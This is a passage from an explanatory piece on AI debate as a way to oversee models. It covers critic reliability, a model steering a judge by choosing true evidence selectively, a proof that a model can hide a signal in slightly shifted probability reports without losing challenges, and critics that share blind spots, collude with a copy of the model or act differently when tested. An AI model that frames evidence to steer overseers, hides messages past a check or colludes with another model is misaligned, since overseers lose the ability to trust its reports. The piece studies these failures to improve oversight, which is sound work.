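The experiment also didn't test opposed interests. According to its prompt, the critic would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge found correct, so it had a reason to agree with good solutions and usually did. Its disagreement alone was therefore informative. In the Gemini pairing, it disagreed with 35 of 45 wrong solutions and only 1 of 75 correct ones. A critic that gained from every rejection would have disagreed with all 120, and the judge could have learned only from objections it could check.

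In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's. An engineer who trusted this critic could have adopted its verdicts and done about as well as the judges. If she suspects it has a stake in the outcome, she needs to check its objections herself.

Checking is harder on some tasks than on others. Critics raised false objections to about 1 or 2% of the logic solutions but to between 3 and 11% of the programs, usually because they traced the program incorrectly. In one case, the critic skipped a line that updated a counter, concluded that the program gave the wrong output, and repeated the mistake after the model had pointed out the missing line. Elasky and colleagues think such errors are easy to make plausible to a judge that isn't running the code. The engineer can run it to see whether the objection is correct.

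### A correct verdict that still steers the judge

Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the model may still be able to influence the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the model can show this with several sets of true evidence. If the model's goals also include getting the judge to blame neglected maintenance, it can pick the set that points to that cause. It can also choose how to frame and order the facts.

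Opposed interests do not prevent this, because the two AIs are opposed only over the verdict. The critic gains if the judge decides that the bridge is safe, but gains nothing by correcting the judge's beliefs about maintenance, so neither AI has a reason to bring out the missing facts. Similarly, a model might correctly show the engineer that her program damages files, but choose only examples that make one supplier's component look responsible.

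Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate about a long computation with random steps. At each step, the model reports the probability that the next digit is 1 rather than 0, and the digit is then drawn with that probability. The critic may challenge any report, and the judge checks only the challenged one. The judge has to estimate the true probability from samples, so the check tolerates small errors. The model can therefore shift every report slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact, with little effect on its chance of winning.

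For example, suppose the true probability is 0.5 at each of 10,000 steps, and the model reports 0.51 for one value of the hidden fact and 0.49 for the other. The digits will contain about 5,100 ones in the first case and 4,900 in the second, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone who knows the code can recover the hidden fact about 98% of the time, although no single report is far enough off to lose a challenge. With half the shift, the model would need four times as many steps to send the signal as reliably.

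As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge a persistent drift over many steps as well as a single bad report. Looking at 100 times as many steps reveals shifts one tenth the size, but the judge has to do more checking. The remedy catches reports that lean consistently in one direction, but it would not stop the model from choosing among accurate arguments, as in the bridge example.

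The theorems measure how much information a transcript carries about a hidden fact, not whether framing changes what people believe. Some of the extra information could be true and useful to the judge. But the theorems show that a correct verdict and locally accurate claims don't establish that the model had no other influence.

### Two copies of one model

A critic that makes the same mistakes as the model will not find the evidence the engineer needs. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where the critic was a copy of the model, it endorsed a wrong solution in 7 to 20% of all cases, which was 22 to 53% of the cases where the solution was wrong, depending on the pairing. In at least 85% of the misses the AI reviewer examined, the critic accepted the model's framing of the problem and then checked the solution within it.

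This looks like a shared blind spot, but the experiment had no critics from a different model family for comparison. Some of those solutions might have fooled any critic.

The engineer may wrongly treat the critic's failure to refute an answer as independent evidence that the answer is right. Suppose she has measured the critic on other models' answers and found that it catches 90% of the wrong ones. She then expects a payoff of 0.58 per answer from accepting whatever it cannot refute. But if half of this model's wrong answers come from a blind spot that the critic shares, the critic catches only 45% of the model's wrong answers, and her payoff is 0.04. Adding more copies of the critic can raise the catch rate to at most 50%, for a payoff of 0.10. Adding one critic with the same 45% catch rate but independent errors would raise her payoff to about 0.34.

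A critic that is a copy of the model might also share its interests. If both gained whenever the engineer accepted an answer, neither would gain from exposing a wrong one, and Milgrom and Roberts's result would no longer apply. Suppose the critic catches 90% of wrong answers when it tries, but there is a 30% chance that it secretly sides with the model. The engineer's payoff then falls from 0.58 to 0.26.

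Two AIs don't cooperate just because they are copies of the same model. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, opposite rewards were enough to make a model attack its own solutions. But those rewards covered only the judge's votes on mathematics problems, so the experiment doesn't show what two copies would do if both could gain from an answer that neither reward was designed to penalise.

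Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic on a small set of answers whose correctness the developers already know. The engineer could use wrong diagnoses that this model has produced, since errors that people invent may fall outside the blind spot. The test would still be better at detecting shared errors than shared interests, because the critic might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.
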